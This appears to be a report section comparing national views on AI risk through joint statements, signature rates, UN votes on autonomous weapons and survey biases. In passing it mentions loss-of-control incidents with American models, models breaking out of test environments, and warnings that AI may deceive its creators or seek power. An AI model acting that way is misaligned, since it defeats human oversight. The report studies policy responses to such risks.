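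In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the others. This looks like a stronger objection to Chan's explanation, but it isn't a proper test, because the explanation concerns people who work with scarce chips and many Asian-educated researchers work in American laboratories. A proper test would compare Chinese-educated researchers in China with those in the United States. If Chan is right, the group in China should give clearly later dates for take-off. No published survey seems to have made this comparison.

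Scarce compute may not fully explain Chinese views of AI. Liu works for a Chinese company, yet he expects AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run models efficiently. His forecast is about one skill, not take-off, but it suggests he doesn't think progress is slow. Official concern has also grown while chips remained scarce. Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, and a senior cybersecurity official later warned of an extreme form of it, citing the incidents with American models. Chan himself reports these changes. They suggest that Chinese views of the danger depend on what AI systems do anywhere in the world, as well as on how many chips China has.

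## Joint statements on AI risk and who signed them

Some of the Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe have also signed joint warnings with American, Canadian and British colleagues. Signatories' views are easier to compare than those in separate essays, because everyone who signs accepts the same words. But organisers publish only the names of people who agreed, so a list of signatories can't show what share of researchers would have refused.

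### Three ways of collecting agreement

An open letter starts with a finished text, and anyone who qualifies can add their name. The best-known one on AI risk is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories want preventing human extinction by AI to be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 370 people had signed at its launch, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The organisers confirmed identities by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

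In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a letter with a much stronger demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, as well as strong public support. An early count on the letter's website, *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates as well as religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Because the group is so broad, the total is weak evidence of what researchers in any one country think.

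"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had a narrower group of signatories, all of whom worked at companies building the most advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

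The second kind of text comes from an invited group that drafts it together. Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both at Tsinghua University in Beijing) started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The founders deliberately brought Chinese and Western scientists together, so the presence of both doesn't show how common their views are in either place.

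Singapore has held two similar meetings, in April 2025 and May 2026, to agree on which safety problems most need research. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the 2025 list to reflect the spread of autonomous AI agents and the growth of misuse. The organisers hope it will encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research. A list of research topics is easier to agree on than a rule, because people who disagree about slowing AI down can still support research on how to control it.

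The third kind is a scientific report with advisers whom governments nominate. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues published its 2026 edition in February, with more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel that includes nominees from 29 countries. The report reviews evidence rather than making demands. A country's place on the panel shows that its government took part, but not that its researchers accept every finding. Even the nominee may disagree with some, because the experts writing the report had the final say. A review can also describe a disagreement, while the drafters of a joint statement must leave the disputed point out or find wording that both sides accept.

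### What short wording leaves out

Organisers who want a long and impressive list of signatories have a good reason to keep their statement short. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 letter, argued that its brevity was essential because every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. If nine in ten researchers accept each of five claims, independently of the others, only about 59% (0.9⁵) accept all five. A letter making one of those claims could therefore attract about 50% more people than a letter making all five, even if researchers' opinions were the same in both cases.

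The 2023 statement is so short that people with very different views can sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could reasonably call reducing that risk a global priority, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. The statement also doesn't say what anyone should do about the risk, so one signatory may want a treaty while another, from a different country, may want their own country to build the technology first.

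"Pacing the Frontier" shows unusually clearly that people with different views signed the same request, because 70 of the first 1,134 signatories added a public comment. The copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes an OpenAI employee who was afraid of every future without a negotiated slowdown soon, and an Anthropic employee who didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. A Google engineer wanted to work with China because it had shown interest in cooperating on safety, but an OpenAI employee in robotics wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced.

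Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, criticised the letter for this vagueness, pointing out that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking out of their test environments or future machines replacing humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees that the wording is deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but thinks this was the right choice because it let people support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the danger is. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many want one now.

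### Signatures per researcher

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said the signatories of the 2023 statement came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), in a copy of the page archived on 31 May 2023, gives each person's employer and marks some of them as "AI Scientists". It displays 106 AI scientists who had a post at a university or public research institute. They worked in about 25 countries, so the Center's description is fair, but 66 of them (62%) worked in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. The page displays only part of the full list, so these counts are minimums.

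A country with more researchers will tend to have more signatories, even if its researchers are no keener to sign. To allow for this, we can divide the number of signatories by an estimate of how many researchers in each place could have signed. The University College London (UCL) survey of 2024 provides a rough one. The team's list held 165,226 authors of AI papers, and 25% of the people who answered worked in the United States. If the same share holds for all the authors, about 41,300 of them worked there, and the American rate is

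40 / 41,300 ≈ 0.00097,

or 9.7 signatories per 10,000 authors. The last column of the table uses another denominator, the 675 researchers with papers at the NeurIPS 2019 conference whose workplaces Sheehan and Zhuang reported.

| Place of work | Academic signatories | Estimated AI authors | Signatories per 10,000 AI authors | Signatories per 100 authors in NeurIPS sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
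| United States | 40 | 41,300 | 9.7 | 10 |
| European Union | 21 | 47,900 | 4.4 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 18,200 | 6.6 | no figure |
| China | 3 | 13,200 | 2.3 | 4 |

The EU had almost twice as many signatories as the UK, but a lower rate per AI author. The EU's rate is less than half the American rate with the UCL sample as the denominator, but three times the American rate with the NeurIPS sample. This is because the samples have different geographic distributions. The UCL team included many people who apply AI in other sciences, and more of its respondents lived in the EU than worked in the United States, while the NeurIPS sample had about six times as many authors in the United States as in Europe. It isn't obvious which sample better represents the people who could have signed, so we can't tell from these figures whether American or European researchers were keener on the statement.

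Both denominators are imperfect. The people who answered the UCL survey may come from a different mix of countries than those who didn't. The signatories in the table are all academics, while both samples include company researchers, who are probably more common in the United States. Even so, if every European author in the NeurIPS sample was an academic, the American rate would catch up with the European rate only if fewer than about a third of the US-based authors were academics.

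Canada had 14 academic signatories and the United States had 40. Canada very likely had more signatories per eligible researcher. This would be true if the United States had more than about 2.9 times as many eligible researchers, and it has over eight times Canada's population. But half of the 14 worked at the University of Toronto, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose name comes first on the list. The high Canadian rate may therefore be due more to colleagues persuading each other than to anything particular to Canada.

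China comes last on every measure in the table. At the American rate, it would have had about 13 academic signatories by the UCL estimate, or seven or eight by the NeurIPS sample, rather than three. The UCL questionnaire was in English, so the UCL estimate probably undercounts researchers in China, and the true Chinese rate could be lower still. But with so few signatories, a single signature changes the Chinese rate by a third. A later version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page adds Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, which would raise the Chinese count to four.

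### Why a missing name says little

Even in the United States, only about one AI author in a thousand appears among the academic signatories of the 2023 statement, but not signing it doesn't imply disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that asked people whether they agreed with the statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters did, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither group consists of AI researchers, but the polls show that far more people can agree with a statement than sign it.

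Kestin and Soares also polled the audience before a Harvard talk on the dangers of superintelligence, and 93% agreed with the sentence. These people had chosen to attend, much as others choose to sign a letter or accept an invitation to a safety meeting, so their high agreement is not surprising.

Some researchers never heard of the statement, and others dislike signing petitions or distrust the organisers. Some think that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The Center for AI Safety replies that extinction is one of many urgent risks, along with misinformation, bias and cyberattacks, and that some remedies, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, would help with several of them. This is a reasonable reply about policy, but it doesn't make the signatories more representative of researchers.

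Whether someone signs can also depend on a statement's wording. The Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that Meta's leaders had not signed its statement. Three years later, Meta's chief AI scientist and about 60 other employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day. They may have become more worried or just found the new request easier to accept. Disagreement is clearest when someone explains why they refused to sign. In July 2026, Anthropic did not sign a letter from other companies on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three days later it published its own position, which again warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, according to Willison.

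The share of people who signed can be estimated better for "Pacing the Frontier" than for the 2023 statement, though by company instead of by country. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, counted signatures on the evening of 28 July and divided them by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
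| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were thus about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, although both companies endorsed the letter. The figures are a little rough because Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also pick up mentions in the comments. akrolsmir's copy from the same day has slightly fewer signatures for all three companies. The denominator for Google also seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. If so, the rate for Google as a whole is well below 1.9%.

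Gaps this large between American companies are a reason for caution when comparing countries. If one country's researchers work mainly at companies whose leaders have signed a letter, and another's mainly at companies whose leaders have not, the signature rates could differ widely even if the researchers held the same views. Signing openly can also feel risky. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 asked to remain anonymous, although the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI were on the list.

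The letter's signatories can't be sorted by country, because the public list gives only their employers. Four American companies account for 1,116 of the first 1,134 names. Some of those at Google presumably worked in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. The letter is therefore evidence about people in American companies, wherever they live or come from.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed together

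The joint texts go further than one might expect from the public quarrel between the two countries.

| Demand | Text | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Scientists in China and the West |
| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | IDAIS-Oxford, 2023 | Scientists in China and the West |
| Forbid AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators | IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | Scientists in China and the West |
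| Make developers prove that their systems will not cross these lines | IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | Scientists in China and the West |
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientists in China and the West |
| Prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | IDAIS-London, 2026 | Scientists in China and the West |
| Develop tools for slowing automated AI research | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Almost only staff of American companies |

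The Oxford demand appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives the Venice text, which also suggests that countries could refuse market access to developers who don't meet global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds calls for emergency preparedness and for research into how to check safety claims independently.

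"Pacing the Frontier" is the only request in the table from a single side, and it is among the mildest. Its signatories want a way to slow down automated AI research, while the Beijing statement would forbid AI that improves itself without human control. The lack of Chinese names on "Pacing the Frontier" therefore doesn't imply opposition to its aim. The organisers collected signatures in American companies and addressed the US government, which a researcher at DeepSeek or Moonshot would have had little reason to petition.

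Demands made by only one side tend to concern which country stays ahead. Amodei's call for tighter chip export controls is one example, and none of the joint demands in the table resembles it. Signatories from both countries have instead supported measures against dangers that would threaten both, whoever caused them. The organisers had to choose such topics to get a joint text, so this pattern doesn't show that scientists in the two countries disagree about everything else.

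The most recent joint statements focus on misuse by third parties. In London the scientists warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese organisation made a similar appeal after unofficial talks on biosecurity. NTI and CACDA's *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026) calls for cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing modern biology, including where AI is involved. The focus may have shifted because each government can accept limits on terrorists and criminals more easily than limits on its own laboratories, but it may also just reflect the rapid improvement in AI's hacking abilities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that the meeting before London concentrated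 on AI that doesn't follow human intentions, and the London text still mentions loss of control.

It is much less clear how many Chinese scientists support these demands. Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2023 statement and helped found IDAIS. He and Andrew Yao both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Yao had also signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts, as the profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show, and he signed again in London. The six joint texts with Chinese signatories are therefore closer to one piece of evidence that a few eminent scientists have held the same view for several years than to six independent pieces of evidence about Chinese opinion.

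These scientists seem to believe what they sign, rather than signing out of politeness to foreign colleagues. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", a fear that matches one of the red lines from Beijing. MIRI campaigns against superintelligence and was looking for encouraging examples, so its collection shows that such views exist in China but not that they are typical.

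The Western signatories overlap as well. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the IDAIS texts from Beijing and Venice. Bengio helped to found IDAIS and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which also lists Russell, Yao and Zhang. The overlap extends to a text that began outside the West. In 2025 an alliance of science organisations linked to China's Belt and Road programme hosted the launch of a research network on AI governance. Yi Zeng and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh issued the network's joint statement (AIR Net, 2025), and both had signed the 2023 statement.

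## Open letters, government experts and votes on autonomous weapons

AI researchers were signing open letters about autonomous weapons almost eight years before the 2023 statement on extinction. The first large one appeared on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories warned against starting a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. By August 2017, more than 3,100 researchers had signed (Stop Killer Robots, 2017).

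The request was narrower than a ban on all such weapons. A researcher could sign it and still support a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun is defensive. They could also support a drone that finds a target and then waits for a soldier's approval.

Stop Killer Robots names well-known signatories and their employers, such as Barbara Grosz of Harvard University. It gives no count by country, and nobody else seems to have published one, so we can't estimate signature rates for the United States, Europe and China as we could for the 2023 statement.

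A second letter, dated 20 August 2017, came from founders of AI and robotics companies. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was one of the main organisers. The press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) counts 116 founders from 26 countries and says they want an international ban. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) repeats that claim in its headline but points out that the letter itself is more cautious. The founders ask governments to work hard at preventing an arms race, so a founder who wanted limits on these weapons but no ban could have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) reproduces the text and counts 110 signatures.

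The 2017 letter lists founders by their company's country. The signatories included founders of companies in Denmark, Canada and France, and the copy in Geopolitic.ro's *Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2021) lists at least 14 founders of American companies. One of the 14, Stuart Russell, is British but appears under the United States because he co-founded a company there.

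### How the Geneva expert group works

The founders addressed their letter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. In December 2016 the treaty's members agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, the day after the date on the founders' letter, but the organisers cancelled the meeting for lack of money.

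The group is "open-ended", meaning every member state may send a delegation. Delegations consist mostly of diplomats, often with military officers and government lawyers and sometimes with engineers. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* summarises the group's mandate, which was to use ten days of meetings in 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument, drawing on legal, military and technological expertise.

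The group adopts a text if no state objects, without a vote, so a text can pass without every state supporting it. For example, a United Nations transcript shows that near the end of the last session, Türkiye's delegation said it was ready to join the consensus, but only on its own stated understanding of the elements in the report. Someone who read only the adopted report would miss that condition.

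Delegates such as Türkiye's normally speak from government-approved instructions. An engineer in the American delegation who privately wanted a ban would still have to present the American position, and so would her replacement if she resigned.

The chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work (transcript in United Nations, 2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text included a definition of the weapons that all 128 countries accepted. The text left open whether any future instrument would be legally binding, which was the main question for the review conference in November.

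### What the states want

The positions below are those that governments took in 2025 and 2026, except that China's dates from 2018 and India's rests on its votes.

| State or group | Position |
| --- | --- |
| United States | More work by consensus, towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Too early for restrictions or bans |
| China | A ban on using fully autonomous weapons, under a narrow definition |
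| India | Voted against the first UN resolution in 2023, but did not oppose the one in 2025 |
| European Union | An "ambitious negotiating mandate", with the legal form left open |
| Ukraine | Supports a protocol, or would accept one |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating a binding agreement |

The American, Russian and EU positions come from EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), and Ukraine's from LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which follows a report in the *Guardian*. Ukraine's position is surprising because one might expect a country that relies on drones to defend itself to resist new rules on them, as the United States and Russia do.

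European states do not all agree. Austria introduced the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026. But Poland abstained in December 2025 on a text that most states supported.

States that favour rules give both moral and legal reasons. Egypt's representative said in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The legal argument is that autonomous weapons make the laws of war harder to obey. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate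 ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the laws already apply to such weapons. Opponents of new rules can reply that the existing ones are enough if armies follow them.

### Bans that cover few weapons

Before the agreement of September 2026, states used very different definitions. The US Department of Defense uses a broad one, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. China's 2018 position paper for the expert group gave five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it:

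- they are lethal;
- they operate without human intervention throughout the whole process of carrying out a task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, situations or targets;
- they learn by themselves, and can develop beyond what humans expect.

A soldier might launch a drone that searches a battlefield for tanks, recognises one with its camera and attacks without asking anyone. This drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but China's definition excludes it because the soldier can call it back at any time, it attacks only tanks and its software doesn't learn after launch.

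Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. China therefore gave up almost nothing by calling for a ban in 2018. Its proposal also covered only the use of such weapons, so China could have kept developing them. The United States used the broader definition and opposed a ban. A table showing only whether each country supports a ban would make China look much stricter than the United States, though neither position would have stopped either country's army from building the tank-hunting drone.

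Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly proposes banning unpredictable weapons and those that directly target humans. Tanks have people inside them, so whether a drone that hunts tanks would remain legal depends on the details of these proposals.

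The same problem affects surveys. Researchers who say they oppose "lethal autonomous weapons" may be imagining the broad category or one close to China's, and two countries' results could differ because respondents picture different machines. Future questionnaires could avoid much of this uncertainty by including an agreed definition with two or three examples.

### Votes in the General Assembly

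The UN General Assembly can't make binding law on weapons, but it publishes how each state votes, so its records are the best source on where states stand. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to its First Committee, where all 193 members have a seat, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
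| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | not reported | Negotiate an instrument |

The requests became stronger while support stayed about the same. In December 2025, 164 of the 177 states that voted (93%) were in favour, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

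In October 2026 the opponents were the same apart from Burundi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against the text, but the newspaper doesn't name the abstainers, so China may have abstained again or supported it.

Some states changed position. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists India among the five opponents in 2023, but in 2025 India neither opposed the text nor abstained. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports, but against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026.

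The United States may have changed its vote partly because a request for a report is easier to accept than a step towards negotiations. But in December 2025 it also opposed a much milder resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5. The presidency had changed hands in January 2025, and the new government's policy seems a likelier explanation. American weapons specialists as a group are very unlikely to have changed their minds to match within two years, so anyone who used the American vote to measure expert opinion would have recorded a reversal that probably never happened.

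A state can also vote against a text while agreeing with its main idea. In the same session, France and the United Kingdom voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, although both governments have said publicly that humans must keep control of their nuclear weapons. They must have objected to something else in the text, perhaps its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

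### Endorsements at the military AI summits

Since 2023 a separate series of summits has produced voluntary texts on responsible military AI. The texts don't ban any weapon, so they should be easier to accept than a treaty. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

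The United States gave its support at both the summits and the General Assembly up to 2024 and refused it afterwards. China endorsed the summit text in 2023 but abstained at the UN that year. A single endorsement or abstention is therefore weak evidence of a government's general attitude, and even weaker evidence of its experts' attitudes. Russia can't be compared on the same basis because the Dutch hosts did not invite it in 2023.

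### The review conference of November 2026

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 42 in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 of the convention's 128 members among them, just over half. That might have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting, but the convention decides by consensus.

LB.ua reported that more than 100 states at the conference favoured a new treaty, while The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 wanted binding rules and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Both figures are consistent with the 163 votes in October, because the Assembly has more members than the conference and its text called for negotiations, which a state can support without having decided that the result must be binding.

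Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and its procedural objections led the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions premature. The United States also opposed binding rules but supported further work, so the common summary of the week as "opposition from Russia and the United States" combines two rather different positions.

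Negotiators reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. Under its new two-year mandate, the expert group may recommend that any instrument it develops become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

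The draft of the official conference report is less informative than the voting records in New York. According to EconoTimes, the draft recorded a final declaration, the expert group's estimated costs for 2027 and a place for autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of a 2028 meeting. It did not name the governments that had prevented a stronger mandate. Because nobody votes in Geneva, claims about who blocked what depend on journalists and campaigners, and campaigners have an interest in naming the states they want to pressure.

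### Do independent experts follow their governments?

If independent experts mostly adopted their government's view, American researchers would be fairly relaxed about autonomous weapons and Austrian researchers would strongly oppose them. The United States is the only country where the evidence allows even a rough test of this.

In the United States, researchers and the government seem to disagree. Most respondents to the 2019 governance survey, more than half of whom worked in North America, strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. The US government opposed a binding treaty at the time. Someone can refuse to help build a weapon and still think a treaty would be useless because Russia would ignore it. But respondents also rated treaties on autonomous weapons as an important problem to manage, so it is unlikely that most of them shared the government's view.

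American military officers' views may be closer to their government's, but Lushenko's experiment can't show this because it measured their trust in the technology, not their views on legal limits. Even if officers did agree with the government, they work for it, so we couldn't tell whether they had followed its policy, helped to shape it or reached the same conclusion from experience.

Comparing groups within the 2019 survey provides a second, weaker test. The American, Chinese and European governments take different positions on these weapons, but researchers with first degrees from all three places generally considered weapons the least acceptable kind of military work. Researchers' views therefore seem to vary less between countries than governments' do. But the groups were small, and most of the China-educated respondents lived abroad, where the Chinese government had less influence over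 them.

European researchers opposed weapons work, and most European governments want negotiations. This could mean that experts follow their governments, but it fits equally well with governments following experts, or with both responding to the same public opinion. Comparing Poland with Austria would be more useful, because both are in the EU but their governments have taken different positions. No survey has enough respondents from each country to make that comparison.

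The American change of vote could serve as a natural experiment. If experts follow their government, opposition to autonomous weapons among American researchers should have fallen after 2025, compared with researchers in countries whose policy stayed the same. Nobody has repeated the 2019 questions since then. Even if somebody did and found a fall, the growth of military work at technology companies could also explain it.

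Most other countries lack usable evidence for a comparison. There is no known survey of researchers or officers in Russia on autonomous weapons, though Russia did more than any other state to slow the talks. The University College London team has published no separate results for India. The Chinese surveys of 2021 and 2023 were about other subjects, and the study of British officers, like the American one, was about trust. Usable evidence is also missing for Israel, Türkiye and Iran, and for Brazil, Mexico and the other states that proposed negotiations.

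A new survey would be especially valuable in Ukraine. Many Ukrainian engineers and officers have direct experience of drones in combat, which very few respondents to the existing surveys can have had, and their government has not joined the United States and Russia in resisting a protocol. The engineers' and officers' answers could help show whether using increasingly autonomous weapons in a war makes specialists more or less willing to limit them.

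## How samples, languages and caution can produce a national gap

A survey can report different averages for two countries whose experts think alike. It may have reached different kinds of people in each country, or people may have interpreted the question or used the rating scale differently, or held back what they thought. These problems can also hide a real disagreement, so finding one doesn't show that a reported gap is too large.

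### People outside the sampling frame

AI Impacts sends its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who have published at leading conferences and in leading journals, all of which use English. An invited researcher in Shanghai reads English papers and has probably seen the same arguments about extinction as a researcher in Boston. An engineer who publishes only in Chinese, or not at all, may never have seen them. The sampling frame therefore probably makes Chinese and American specialists look more alike than they are, though testing this would require asking the same questions of the people it leaves out.

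The 2023 edition also left out the main AI ethics conferences, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Many researchers in that field care more about present harms, such as discrimination, than about extinction. Leaving them out makes the Western estimates of extinction risk too high and the gap with Asia too small if they are more common in the United States and Europe than in Asia, and has the reverse effect if they are more common in Asia.

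### Emigrants as stand-ins

In the 2019 governance survey, most of the people with Asian first degrees worked outside Asia. Other surveys of researchers also reach few people who live there. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, 98 of about 540 researchers (18%) lived in Asia, compared with 45% in North America. A percentage based on 98 people has a standard error of up to five points, and splitting the group by country would increase it. But the survey recorded both where people lived and where they came from, so analysts could in principle compare emigrants with people who stayed.

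The 2019 data offer weak evidence that place of work matters more than place of study. Zhang and colleagues analysed the ratings of all 13 governance problems together, holding gender and type of employer constant. Respondents with American and Chinese first degrees rated the problems almost equally high (a difference of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.08). But respondents who worked in the United States rated them 0.20 points lower than those who worked in China, with a standard error of 0.09. This difference was not significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, and very few respondents worked in China. If the difference is real, grouping people by first degree hides part of the gap between experts in the two countries.

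Emigration could also create a gap, because the people who leave for foreign laboratories may be the ones who expect most from AI. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there about AI rapidly improving itself. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo did not think this was possible, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. If researchers in China share this view, the early dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that Asian-educated respondents gave in 2023 may come largely from emigrants.

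That is weak evidence, since Weibo users are not a sample of researchers and the study describes its international findings as speculative. Several European participants, especially from Germany and the United Kingdom, were also sceptical, and one PhD student contrasted this with the mindset of Silicon Valley. So using emigrants as stand-ins could widen or narrow a reported gap.

### Who replies

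Respondents and non-respondents in 2019 showed no clear difference by region, and about 12% of each group worked in Asia. They differed more clearly in seniority. A third of respondents were PhD students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and respondents had a mean h-index (a measure of how much someone publishes and how often others cite it) of 14, compared with 20 for non-respondents. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all the characteristics together, only working in academia and having a lower h-index clearly predicted a reply. This matters for national comparisons if one country's researchers are younger than another's.

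Grace and colleagues did a similar check in 2023, using public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. The last column of the table applies their ratios to the survey's overall response rate of 15%.

| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the overall rate | Implied response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
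| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

The lower response rate in Asia probably makes the pooled date for HLMI slightly too late, because people educated in Asia gave earlier dates. But it doesn't create a gap between regions unless people's opinions affect whether they reply, and do so more strongly in one region than in another.

Suppose half the researchers in each of two regions are worried about extinction. In the first region, 20% of the worried researchers reply to a survey and 10% of the others do. In the second, 15% of both groups reply. Worried researchers would then make up 67% of the replies from the first region and 50% from the second, and comparing response rates would not reveal the problem, because both are 15%.

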